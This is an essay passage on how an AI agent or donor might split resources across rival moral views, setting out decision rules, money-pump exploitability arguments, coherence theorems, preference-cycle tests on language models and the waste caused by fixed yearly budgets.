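# Coherence and exploitability of AI agents that split resources across moral views

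## What does it mean for an AI to split resources across moral views?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters morally, rather than about the facts. A person may know how many shrimp a farm raises and how the farm kills them, and still not know whether any of it matters. Philosophers describe this uncertainty with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0% and 100%. An agent's credences in a set of rival moral views, exactly one of which is right, add up to 100%. A moral view can be a worked-out theory, such as utilitarianism, which says one ought to bring about the greatest total welfare, or a looser opinion about which projects deserve money.

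An agent with credence in several moral views can combine them in one calculation and choose the option that scores best, or it can divide its money, time or computing power among the views. Most of the literature is written with human donors in mind, but the decision rules need only credences, options and values as inputs, so they apply equally to an AI agent that manages a budget or divides its own effort among tasks.

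### One budget under four rules

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 and two charities to give to, one that helps people and one that improves the lives of farmed shrimp. The agent has 90% credence in a humans-only view and 10% in an all-animals view. Each unit of money does 1 unit of good at the human charity on either view. At the shrimp charity, a unit does no good on the humans-only view and 1,000 units of good on the all-animals view, because shrimp are numerous and cheap to help. These figures are invented and assume that the hundredth unit of money does as much good as the first.

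The simplest rule is to follow whichever view has the most credence, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, the human charity gets all 100. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, object that the rule ignores stakes, since a view with 51% credence on which an option is slightly better overrides a view with 49% credence on which that option is catastrophic. The result also depends on how one counts views, a problem that Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate with ten varieties of utilitarianism. If we split the humans-only view into ten slightly different versions at 9% each, the all-animals view, at 10%, becomes the favourite and gets the whole budget, even though the agent is no more confident in it than before.

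An agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness considers the stakes as well as its credences. Choiceworthiness is how good an option is on a given moral view. To score an option, the agent multiplies the option's choiceworthiness on each view by its credence in that view and adds the results. Expected-utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, treats uncertainty about the weather the same way. A unit of money at the human charity scores (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) = 1, and a unit at the shrimp charity scores (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 1,000) = 100. The agent therefore gives everything to the shrimp charity, since each unit moved to the human charity would lower total expected choiceworthiness by 99. An agent that always maximizes one fixed weighted sum like this is a single maximizer.

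The sum makes sense only if both views measure value on a common scale. The figures above assume such a scale by putting the human charity at 1 on both views. Suppose instead that helping people matters 1,000 times as much on the humans-only view as on the all-animals view. Then the human charity scores (0.9 × 1,000) + (0.1 × 1) = 900.1 per unit against 100 for the shrimp, and the whole budget goes to the human charity instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count the need for such conversions among the most important criticisms of the rule, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct conversion at all.

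Under fixed shares, each moral view controls a set part of the resources, usually in proportion to credence, and the views do not trade with each other. The human charity gets 90 and the shrimp charity gets 10. The split would be the same if the figure of 1,000 were 2 or a billion. Dividing a view more finely doesn't change the split either, since ten versions of the human-charity view at 9% each still control 90 in total.

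The remaining rule is internal bargaining, in which the agent imagines a delegate for each moral view and does what the delegates would agree on. In a moral parliament, the delegates hold seats in proportion to the agent's credence in each view, and they vote or negotiate over what the agent does as a whole. In the market version, from Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), each delegate owns a share of the resources and may trade with the others. The result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. In the market, this is the fixed-shares outcome, a 90/10 split. With only these two charities available, any change that one delegate prefers is worse for the other, so they can't agree on a trade and the split stays at 90/10.

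A third charity changes that. Suppose a project cuts disease on shrimp farms and cleans up the water that nearby villages drink, and each unit of money spent on it does 0.95 units of good on the humans-only view and 600 on the all-animals view. If the delegates put 50 into the human charity and 50 into this project, the total good rises from 90 units under fixed shares to 97.5 on the humans-only view, and from 10,090 to 30,050 on the all-animals view, so both delegates would agree to the plan. Other plans would also suit both, so the delegates need a further rule to choose among them, such as picking the plan that gives the largest product of the views' gains (the Nash product).

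The parliament is less predictable than the market. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so even a large party has a reason to seek a small one's support. The delegates negotiate believing that this lottery will decide the outcome, but the agent then takes the option with the most votes. In the two-charity case, this may produce no split. Delegates who care only about expected results are indifferent between a 90/10 split and a lottery with 90/10 odds. If they don't agree on the split, the human charity wins the vote and receives all 100.

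This is how much of the 100 goes to the shrimp charity on the original figures as the credence in the all-animals view varies:

| Credence in the all-animals view | Most credible view | Expected choiceworthiness | Fixed shares, or a market with nothing to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 10% | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Under expected choiceworthiness, the agent switches at a credence of 0.1%, or one divided by 1,000. Above that credence, it spends as it would if it were certain that shrimp matter.

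### Why the numbers matter

Published estimates for hens reach a multiplier of 1,000. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, estimated that campaigns to get companies to give up cages spare over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at a cent each. In the same comparison, a year of human life costs about $100 through the Against Malaria Foundation. Someone who values a hen-year and a human year equally should then think the hen campaigns 10,000 times as cost-effective. Someone who values a human year 10 to 100 times as much still gets a ratio of 100 to 1,000, and someone who thinks hens have no moral standing gets zero. The true ratio would be close to 1 only by coincidence, so a single calculation will nearly always heavily favor one cause over the other.

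With insects, the numbers are much larger. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman called Heiyau who is almost sure that insects are not sentient, meaning that they feel nothing. She has read that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe as 11 to 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than there are humans or chickens. The gap is nearer nine orders of magnitude, since humans and chickens each number around 10¹⁰, but the argument still holds. If insects have a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, and a sentient insect would matter as much as a person, the expected number of insects that matter is 10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³, a thousand times the number of people. If a sentient insect would matter only a thousandth as much as a person, insects and humans have equal expected weight at that probability, and at a probability of 1% insects outweigh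 humans by ten thousand to one. Heiyau therefore devotes almost all her time, money and energy to insects, even though she remains almost sure that the project is worthless.

To set a budget, though, a donor needs to know how much good a unit of money does, and a vast population matters for that only if money can reach many of its members cheaply. The hen estimates are in this form. The insect figures show how large the stakes could be, but not how much it costs to help an insect.

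Diminishing returns change this result only slightly. In *Worldview Diversification*, the essay that set out Open Philanthropy's hen comparison, Karnofsky (2016) guessed that in some causes ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. If both charities in the shrimp case follow that curve, and the shrimp charity still scores 100 times as high as the human charity for equal spending, the agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness gives the human charity about 0.14 of its 100. Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns justify spreading money among views whose expected values are fairly close, but probably not among views whose expected values differ by several orders of magnitude.

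### Where splitting comes from

Philosophers and donors arrived at splitting resources by different routes. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post, proposed a parliament as a metaphor that he and Toby Ord thought roughly right but not literally correct. Newberry and Ord, who later wrote it up formally, date the idea to 2006. Bostrom's example was a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, who might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live completely selfishly. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving (2025) last November, adopted a policy it called worldview diversification, which meant putting significant resources behind each outlook it found highly plausible. Karnofsky did not commit it to equal shares. One of his reasons for the policy was that people with different values, if they negotiated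 before knowing which of them would be rich, would probably agree that the rich one should fund some of everybody's causes. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, replied that fixed yearly budgets imply inconsistent relative values. In 2025, Kaczmarek and colleagues gave a philosophical defence of proportional giving, having noticed that donors were already distributing billions of dollars in roughly this way without support from any existing theory.

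### The argument for giving in proportion

Kaczmarek and colleagues begin their defence with a donor, Jane, who cannot decide between two moral views. One recommends giving her fortune to a programme that supplies deworming pills to children far away, and the other recommends giving it to local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that she should divide the money according to her credences. They call this principle Proportionality, which says that someone with x% credence in a view should use x% of their resources as that view recommends.

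To show how far expected choiceworthiness departs from this, they give Jane 60% credence in the deworming view and 40% in the soup-kitchen view, and assume that each view rates its own charity five times as high as the other per dollar. If d% of the money goes to deworming, the split's choiceworthiness is 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d on the deworming view and d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d on the soup-kitchen view. The credence-weighted total is 260 + 0.8d. This rises with d, so Jane should give everything to deworming, which scores 340, compared with 308 for the 60/40 split. Because the stakes are symmetrical, the result comes from deworming's modest lead in credence and not from a difference in how much each view says is at stake.

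Expected choiceworthiness is usually defended by analogy. Expected value is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, so it should also be the standard way to handle uncertainty about morality. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that the analogy fails in two ways. First, a gambler can measure every outcome on one scale, such as money or points, but rival moral views may have no common scale. Second, they think a rule for placing the best bet is the wrong tool for finding the best compromise. They also favour bargaining because it resists fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of enormous value outweighs any modest certain good.

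In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a working paper with its own case for proportional shares, Lloyd considers the worry that the intuition about Jane is only a habit. Many investors spread their savings evenly over the funds they are offered. Given four bond funds and one stock fund, they often put four-fifths into bonds, and they often put four-fifths into stocks when the numbers are reversed. That looks like a mistake, and splitting between moral views might be the same mistake. Lloyd replies that his intuition about donations survives reflection far better than any such intuition about investments. This reply is weak, so the defence of the intuition depends mostly on the claim that moral and factual uncertainty differ in kind.

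Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a sharper objection to the bargaining version. If value increases linearly with spending, an agent that bargains is indifferent between dividing the budget and tossing a weighted coin for all of it. People drawn to splitting would generally be unhappy with the coin toss, so their intuition may be about diminishing returns, or it may be wrong. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness. Lloyd says he isn't sure he shares their reaction to the coin toss.

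Even defenders of Proportionality don't think it is enough on its own. Some choices, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley, can't be divided into shares. And if Jane were split evenly between a view that favours more births and one that favours fewer, her equal gifts to a fertility charity and a contraception charity would cancel out, although buying malaria nets would have been better on both views. Cases like these led Kaczmarek and colleagues to move from simple shares to a market in which the shares are only the starting point.

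### The pressure towards a single maximizer

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that any rule that really differs from expected choiceworthiness must break at least one axiom of expected-utility theory. Their own bargaining rule breaks Independence, which requires, roughly, that an agent's ranking of two options stay the same when each is mixed in equal measure with a third. A bargaining agent can be indifferent between giving everything to one charity and giving everything to another, but strictly prefer a mixture of the two. Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that makes decisions one at a time can end up with a series of choices that every delegate thinks is worse than another available series. They write that such problems push one towards maximizing.

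An agent that kept losing in this way, perhaps through a money pump (a series of choices, each allowed by its preferences, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept), would have a reason to change its rule. An AI agent with access to its own decision procedure might be able to make that change directly. Would such pressures end the split, and if so, which moral view would they favour? An agent that maximizes a single measure of value needs fixed weights for the different views, and coherence alone doesn't determine them. In the shrimp case, one choice of scale sent all 100 to the shrimp, and another, equally consistent choice sent all 100 to people.

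## What makes an agent exploitable?

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what it takes for an agent to behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single quantity. It does so if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms are about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. (A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome.)

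- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. There are no pairs it can't rank.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third lottery Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than having Y for sure, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse.

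An agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness satisfies all four axioms, as long as each moral view does and the scale for comparing the views stays fixed. Rules for splitting or bargaining break different axioms. An agent that prefers one option to another only when every delegate agrees breaks completeness, because its delegates will disagree about most of the things it could fund. An agent that sides with whichever delegates hold most of its credence can break transitivity, and one that ranks options by the Nash product breaks independence. Continuity fails mainly when an absolutist view, such as one on which no benefit is worth any risk of killing someone, determines how the whole budget is spent.

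The axioms alone don't rule out splitting a budget in fixed shares, and they don't require an agent to add up the views' values. Let h and s be the amounts of good that the human charity and the shrimp charity do. An agent that maximizes 0.9 × log(h) + 0.1 × log(s) will spend 90 on people and 10 on shrimp, even if the shrimp charity becomes twice as effective, because doubling s only adds a constant to the total. This agent satisfies all four axioms, leaving aside outcomes where one charity does nothing, which the logarithm makes infinitely bad. But fixed shares can't be justified this way when one project serves both views. Delegates who never trade would pass up the shrimp-farm water project, although a plan that includes it is better on both views, so no ranking that respects both views could put their choice first.

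### A vote that goes round in circles

Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory*, built a money pump against agents that always do what is most probably right. The agent has credence of one-third in each of three moral views, and the views rank three options in a cycle. To put numbers on it, suppose each unit of money does this much good (the figures are invented, and each view uses its own scale):

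| | Option a1 | Option a2 | Option a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| View 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| View 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The agent starts with a budget of 100 committed to a1, which the three views value at 100, 200 and 300. A trader offers to swap a1 for a2. Views 1 and 2 prefer a2, so the swap is right with probability two-thirds, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers a3 for a2, which views 1 and 3 prefer, so the agent accepts again. Finally, the trader offers a1 for a3, for a fee of 1. The value would rise from 100 to 198 on view 2 and from 200 to 297 on view 3, so the agent pays. It now has 99 committed to a1, worth 99, 198 and 297, which is a loss on every view. If the trader charges 1% per cycle, half the budget is gone after 69 cycles.

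An agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness, treating the table's values as a common scale, wouldn't be exploited. Every option averages 2 per unit, so the agent is indifferent to the free swaps but won't trade an expected 200 for 198. An agent that picks one of the three views and sticks with it is also safe. Gustafsson and Torpman defend this kind of rule.

An agent that gives each view a fixed share of the money is also safe from exploitation here. Each delegate puts its third into its own favourite option and turns down every swap, and each view values the overall result at 200. An agent that puts each offer to a majority vote does lose money, because majorities can prefer a2 to a1, a3 to a2 and a1 to a3, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. A moral parliament that votes on offers one at a time would have this problem even if it never divided a budget.

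### Losing to a trader, losing to nobody, and dropping a plan

The voting agent loses money to someone else, but many writers also call an agent exploited when it merely does worse than it could have. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that AI safety writers use "exploitation", "money-pumping" and "Pareto-suboptimal behavior" to mean roughly the same thing, choosing a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some other available strategy in at least one respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Thornley defines exploitation more narrowly, so that an agent is exploited only if someone else gains from its loss.

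The distinction matters because exploitation is the more serious charge. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) is the most thorough defence of money pumps. It rests on the principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. The agent has to know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson doesn't think that ending up with something worse than you could have had is enough to show irrationality. Suppose a trader offers you more and more money in an endless series, but takes it all back, plus a fee, if you never stop accepting. Wherever you stop, you would have done better to stop later, but that doesn't make your preferences irrational.

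This excuse doesn't help an agent with a finite budget. In the shrimp case, the delegates who refuse to trade give up 7.5 units of good on the humans-only view and 19,960 on the all-animals view. They lose this even if the agent never meets a hostile trader. For an AI agent that allocates money every day, such forgone gains are probably a bigger worry than money pumps.

An agent can also make a plan and then fail to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, and it doesn't always lead to a loss. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss Peter Diamond's example of someone who has one indivisible good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright, because the toss gives each a chance. This preference violates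 a principle closely related to independence. Now suppose the coin comes up for Robbie. If she considers only what can still happen, she again has a choice between giving the good to one of them outright and tossing the coin, so she should toss again. An agent that finds two moral views equally credible, and can't divide a decision between them, would have the same problem.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply that chances can matter in themselves, and that an agent who values them may sometimes rationally consider what could have happened as well as what still can. For example, Bobbie has already had his 50% chance, which is a reason not to toss the coin again. If they are right, sharing by lottery doesn't automatically make an agent dynamically inconsistent, because that depends on whether the agent is allowed to consider past chances.

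### Three ways out of the pump

The voting agent was short-sighted because it judged each swap as if it were the last. An agent that knows what offers are coming can work out what it would do at the last choice and reason back to the first, a method called backward induction. It sees that if it holds a3, it will pay 1 to return to a1. Accepting the second swap therefore leads to a1 with 99, and two of the three views rank a2 with 100 higher. So the agent takes the first swap, refuses the second and keeps a2 without paying the trader anything.

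Unfortunately, a more careful trader can beat this. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works on agents who look ahead, provided the exploiter is persistent. It had a weakness, which is that backward induction assumes the agent will trust itself to act rationally later even after it has already done something irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, got around this by using problems in which the move that backward induction prescribes always ends the game. Gustafsson's book has a version that he calls the Upfront Money Pump, and with the numbers above it goes like this:

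1. The trader asks for 1 to go away, leaving the agent with a1 and a budget of 99.
2. If the agent refuses, he offers to swap a1 for a3.
3. If it refuses again, he offers to swap a1 for a2.

The agent would accept the third offer, because two views prefer a2 to a1. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between a3 and a2, and two views prefer a3. That makes the first offer a choice between a1 with 99 and a3 with 100. Views 2 and 3 prefer a1 even after the fee, so the agent pays at the first offer. It could have kept a1 and the full 100 by refusing all three offers. In a longer version of the money pump, the agent pays over a million dollars.

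The agent knew it wouldn't say no three times and made the best of it. Gustafsson accepts that this choice was rational given its preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves, which are the reason it can't trust itself to say no. Rabinowicz had been less sure that exploitability proves irrationality.

Another proposed way to avoid exploitation is resolute choice, which means keeping to an earlier plan even when a fresh evaluation would favour another option. A resolute agent plans to refuse all three offers and then refuses them. Gustafsson considers six versions of this and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers a2 when the third offer arrives, sticking to the plan means choosing against its own preference. If making the plan changed its preferences, it avoided exploitation by giving up its cyclic preferences, which is the result the money-pump argument was meant to support.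 The agent might care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson doesn't see why it should once its reasons for making the plan no longer apply.

The plan might instead make the agent unable to accept later offers. Gustafsson answers that this is an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and that we can always imagine a case where its downsides are too large. This works as an argument about rationality, because he holds that rational preferences must be safe in every possible situation, however unlikely, but it is much weaker as a prediction about software. An AI agent might be able to add a rule against dealing with a certain trader with almost no downside, and its developers would care about how often the cases with large downsides come up.

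Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, thinks the standard defence of the axioms fails for a different reason. In her view, an action is rational to the extent that it serves the agent's underlying desires, and preferences between options only roughly summarise those desires. An agent with cyclic preferences could then avoid the money pump by ignoring or temporarily changing its preferences at the crucial moment, and keep them cyclic the rest of the time. The axioms would bind only agents that want their choices to be stable over time and across contexts. An AI agent or its developers may well want this stability, since an agent whose priorities change with every offer is hard to predict or supervise. But an agent that sticks to fixed shares is stable too.

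The agent could also refuse all trades, which always prevents exploitation but gives up good trades along with bad ones. Thornley proposes a narrower policy, under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. He shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow this policy without ever choosing against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming.

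The voting agent doesn't meet the condition about transitivity. If it follows Thornley's policy in the Upfront Money Pump and turns down the first offer, a1 with 99, it must also turn down a3, because it likes a3 less than a1 with 99. It must then turn down a2, because it likes a2 less than a3. It keeps a1 and its full 100, but only by overruling its own vote at the last offer, where two-thirds of its credence supports swapping a1 for a2.

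### Is there a theorem?

Thornley found that none of the "coherence theorems" cited by AI safety writers shows that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it maximizes expected utility, though these writers have often claimed otherwise. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem establishes which preferences a utility function can represent, but it doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem deals with dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

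Gustafsson's money pumps come closer to what those writers wanted, but they aren't theorems either, because they depend on assumptions that one can deny. The most important assumption is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Thornley's policy and resolute choice both violate it. Gustafsson's arguments for the full versions of transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. Thornley thinks his policy defeats the case for completeness, and concludes that money pumps haven't established the other three axioms either.

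That conclusion is right about the full axioms, but agents that split resources are less safe than it suggests. Gustafsson's money pump against cyclic preferences doesn't assume completeness. Neither does his argument for a weaker version of independence, which forbids an agent that prefers X to Y from preferring the mixture containing Y when each is mixed with the same chance of Z. An agent that votes on each offer is therefore still exploitable, and one that bargains over lotteries may be too. Thornley's argument protects only agents that leave some options unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction. Many decision theorists accept gaps in preferences as long as the gaps could be filled without contradiction, which is impossible if the preferences contain a cycle.

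### Would a real AI agent feel the pressure?

Gustafsson doesn't try to answer whether an advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, which is a separate question from whether it ought to. He says he isn't claiming that money pumps are likely to arise or that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm.

The usual argument that AI will satisfy the axioms is that developers work hard to make systems capable, and a system that others can repeatedly exploit for money isn't very capable. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a Global Priorities Institute working paper, Adam Bales argues that three claims this argument relies on are false. In Harris's summary, the claims are that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected-utility maximizer will do.

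The continuity axiom is the clearest problem for the claim that avoiding exploitation requires maximizing expected utility. Gustafsson admits that his argument for it is not quite a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk of some disaster, the same penny to avoid a 0.0001% risk, and so on for any risk, however small. That looks odd, but each penny buys the agent a lower risk of disaster, so it isn't a sure loss. An AI that regarded some catastrophe as infinitely bad would behave this way, and it might never meet anyone who could profit from this behavior.

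Whether AI will avoid exploitation depends on the resources required. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Bales for the point that behaving as an expected-utility maximizer can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. Checking every preference against every other takes computing power, and an agent may do better to use that power elsewhere and accept a small loss now and then. Training would also tend to remove the losses that actually happen, and a rule such as "don't buy back what you have just sold" can do that without changing the underlying preferences. The problem of scales also affects the claim about prediction, since we can know that an agent is a maximizer without knowing how it compares the moral views.

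*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure toward goal-directed behavior, which is a weaker claim than a theorem. This claim is easier to accept, but the voting agent could stop its losses by moving to fixed shares, adopting one view for good, or maximizing expected choiceworthiness, and the money pump gives it no reason to choose one over the others.

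### Testing language models for cycles

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how coherent the preferences of existing language models are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, asked each model which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one state to the other.

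Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the statistical model fits, the closer the answers are to coming from a single ranking. They found that the answers of larger language models fitted better and were more decisive. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles, which fell below 1% in the largest models.

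For comparison, a model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in 25% of such sets, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. A model that took a majority vote among three unrelated rankings would produce one in about 5.6%. So the largest models don't seem to choose randomly or by majority vote among unrelated views. But real moral views agree on a lot, and a majority vote among similar views would produce far fewer cycles.

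A model with a low rate of preference cycles may still be exploitable. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 1% would leave some 207,000 cycles, and an exploiter needs only one. Many of these might come from near-ties, where the model wouldn't reliably pay to switch. Averaging answers over both orders of the options could hide a weakness that is more useful to an exploiter. If a model picks whichever option comes first, the average is 50% for each, which looks like indifference, but a trader who writes the offers can always put the option he wants to sell in first place.

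The answers are also only stated preferences, since the test involved no budget, fees or plans to carry out. Decisiveness is a weak measure of completeness because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" will choose one even if it has no ranking. Thornley describes a better check, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent then prefers it. A small improvement will sway an indifferent agent but may make no difference to one with no ranking. A forced choice between two causes also gives a model no way to show that it would rather divide 100 between them.

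## What do fixed budgets waste?

Fixed shares protect an agent from the trader who exploited the voting agent, but not from waste. Sempere argues that giving each cause a fixed amount of money every year can leave every view worse off than it needs to be.

Suppose an agent has one fixed yearly budget for animals and another for people. Each budget's delegate funds its best projects first, so moving a little money between the budgets affects only the projects at the bottom of each list. The table shows how much good $100,000 does at the bottom of each list, using invented figures and each view's own units.

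| | Spent on animals | Spent on people |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 animal units | 10 human units |
| Year 2 | 20 animal units | 25 human units |

In year 1, the agent declines to give up 10 human units to gain 50 animal units, which makes sense only if a human unit is worth at least 5 animal units. In year 2, it declines to give up 20 animal units to gain 25 human units, which makes sense only if a human unit is worth at most 0.8 animal units. No single exchange rate fits both choices. Sempere finds such limits on the exchange rate by comparing the last grant that one budget pays for with the best grant that the other budget can't afford.

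The inconsistency makes both views worse off. If the agent moves $100,000 from people to animals in year 1 and the same amount back in year 2, animals gain 50 − 20 = 30 units and people gain 25 − 10 = 15 units. Both delegates prefer this to the fixed budgets, so it is a Pareto improvement. The agent doesn't have to decide how many animal units a human unit is worth, because both gain.

The deal is possible because the amount of good a dollar buys changed by different proportions for the two causes. If it had halved for both in year 2, $100,000 would have bought 25 animal units or 5 human units that year. The human delegate would then want at least $200,000 back for its $100,000, and the animal delegate would pay at most $200,000, so neither could gain.

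### Saving and borrowing

A commenter on Sempere's post objected that this problem does not depend on having several moral views. An agent that cares only about animals also wastes money if it spends the same amount every year. In the example, it could gain 30 animal units by moving $100,000 from year 2 to year 1. An agent that cares only about people could gain 15 human units by saving $100,000 from year 1 for year 2. The trade produces exactly these gains because it is a loan from one delegate to the other. The commenter proposed letting each delegate save and borrow on its own account.

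I think this objection is right about where the waste comes from, but it doesn't make trade unnecessary.

Borrowing from outside costs interest, and some resources can't be saved. If an AI agent leaves a processor idle today, it can't use those hours tomorrow. But delegates who share the processor can swap today's hours for tomorrow's.

The objection also weakens Sempere's case against Open Philanthropy. In 2018, the funder announced that it would probably divide its capital into buckets for different worldviews, each with its own standard for whether to make a grant or save the money. Sempere quotes this as a sign of inconsistent values. But unlike a fixed yearly budget, this plan allows money to be saved, so it already avoids part of the waste in his example.

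Moving money around also has drawbacks. Another commenter pointed out that animal charities could hardly survive if their funding went from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million in successive years. Sempere agreed and suggested rebalancing every few years. The agent also has to estimate what each grant will achieve. Sempere thinks such estimates are fairly advanced for global health, new for animal welfare and very rudimentary for work on the long-term future. He guesses that better ones would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions. But bad estimates can turn a good deal into a loss. For example, if $100,000 buys only 8 human units in year 2, the human delegate ends up 2 units worse off than under fixed budgets.

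### What should the loan cost?

Equal repayment was only one possible deal. If returns stay the same for larger sums, the human delegate gains from any repayment above $40,000, and the animal delegate gains from any repayment below $250,000. With equal credence in the two views, the Nash product is largest at $145,000, halfway between these limits.

Sempere's remaining objection is to this freedom. He calls negotiated exchange rates "dangling" because they depend on things like each side's stubbornness, and he suspects that a funder would do better to ask itself directly how much it values each outcome. A commenter replied that there may be no such value to find, since a moral view's units have no fixed size. Choosing a bargaining rule in advance stops stubbornness from affecting the rate, but the rate still depends on what each delegate could get without a deal.

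Sempere also worries about what a fixed animal budget would do if nearly all animals disappeared. If one koala were left, the whole budget would go to the koala, however much good the money could do for people. This problem arises when budgets are assigned to causes rather than to moral views. In the shrimp case, the human charity also does good under the all-animals view, at 1 unit of good per unit of money. If the shrimp charity's effectiveness fell from 1,000 to below 1, the all-animals delegate would give its 10 units of money to the human charity without any negotiation.

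### How much is there to trade?

Delegates with very different values may rarely find a project worth sharing. A delegate gains from a joint project only if its share of the cost is smaller than the project's value as a fraction of its favourite's value. For example, if a project is 70% as good as the human delegate's favourite charity, that delegate gains only if it pays less than 70% of the cost. The cost shares add up to 100%, so a deal between two delegates needs a project whose relative values add up to more than 100%. If they split the cost equally, the project has to be more than half as good as each one's favourite.

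The shrimp-farm water project passes easily, at 95% on the humans-only view and 60% on the all-animals view, but most real projects wouldn't. If malaria nets are worth only 0.1% as much as a view's top option, such as the best hen campaign, that view's delegate would pay almost nothing towards the nets.

Delegates can find more to trade when their projects interfere with each other. People tend to eat more meat as they become richer, so work against poverty may increase factory farming. The human delegate could avoid the projects most likely to do this, and in return the animal delegate could avoid campaigns that hurt the poor. Loans don't require delegates to share any goals, since in Sempere's example each delegate cares only about its own units. A real donor's potential gain from loans depends on how often and how much the relative value of its grants changes.

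### When the gifts cancel out

Delegates can also waste resources within a single decision, as with Jane's equal gifts to fertility and contraception, a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Procreation. The view that favours more births is total utilitarianism, and the one that favours fewer is anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the two views value the result at:

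- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Under fixed shares, half the budget goes to fertility and half to contraception, and this split is worth 0 on both views. Spending everything on nets is worth 3 on each view. It also maximizes the Nash product, which is the product of the two views' gains, at 9.

Even if each delegate knows what the other wants, each still has reason not to buy nets. The utilitarian delegate's half does 5 units of good at the fertility charity and 1.5 if spent on nets, whatever the anti-natalist delegate does, and the anti-natalist has the same reason to choose contraception. If only one of them buys nets, that delegate ends up at −3.5 and the other at 6.5. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let the delegates make binding contracts.

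Fixed shares also waste resources when the split is uneven. With 70% credence in total utilitarianism, they put 70 of every 100 into fertility and 30 into contraception, and 30 on each side cancels out. The amount wasted is always twice the smaller share, so here it is 60. If the delegates move that 60 into nets and leave the other 40 with the fertility charity, the result scores 1.8 higher on both views.

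### Giraffes and canaries

Some decisions can't be divided. In Mining Safari, another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent can block one shaft, which saves the animals inside and drowns the others. If it blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. If it splits its bricks between the shafts, debris washes in and all the animals die.

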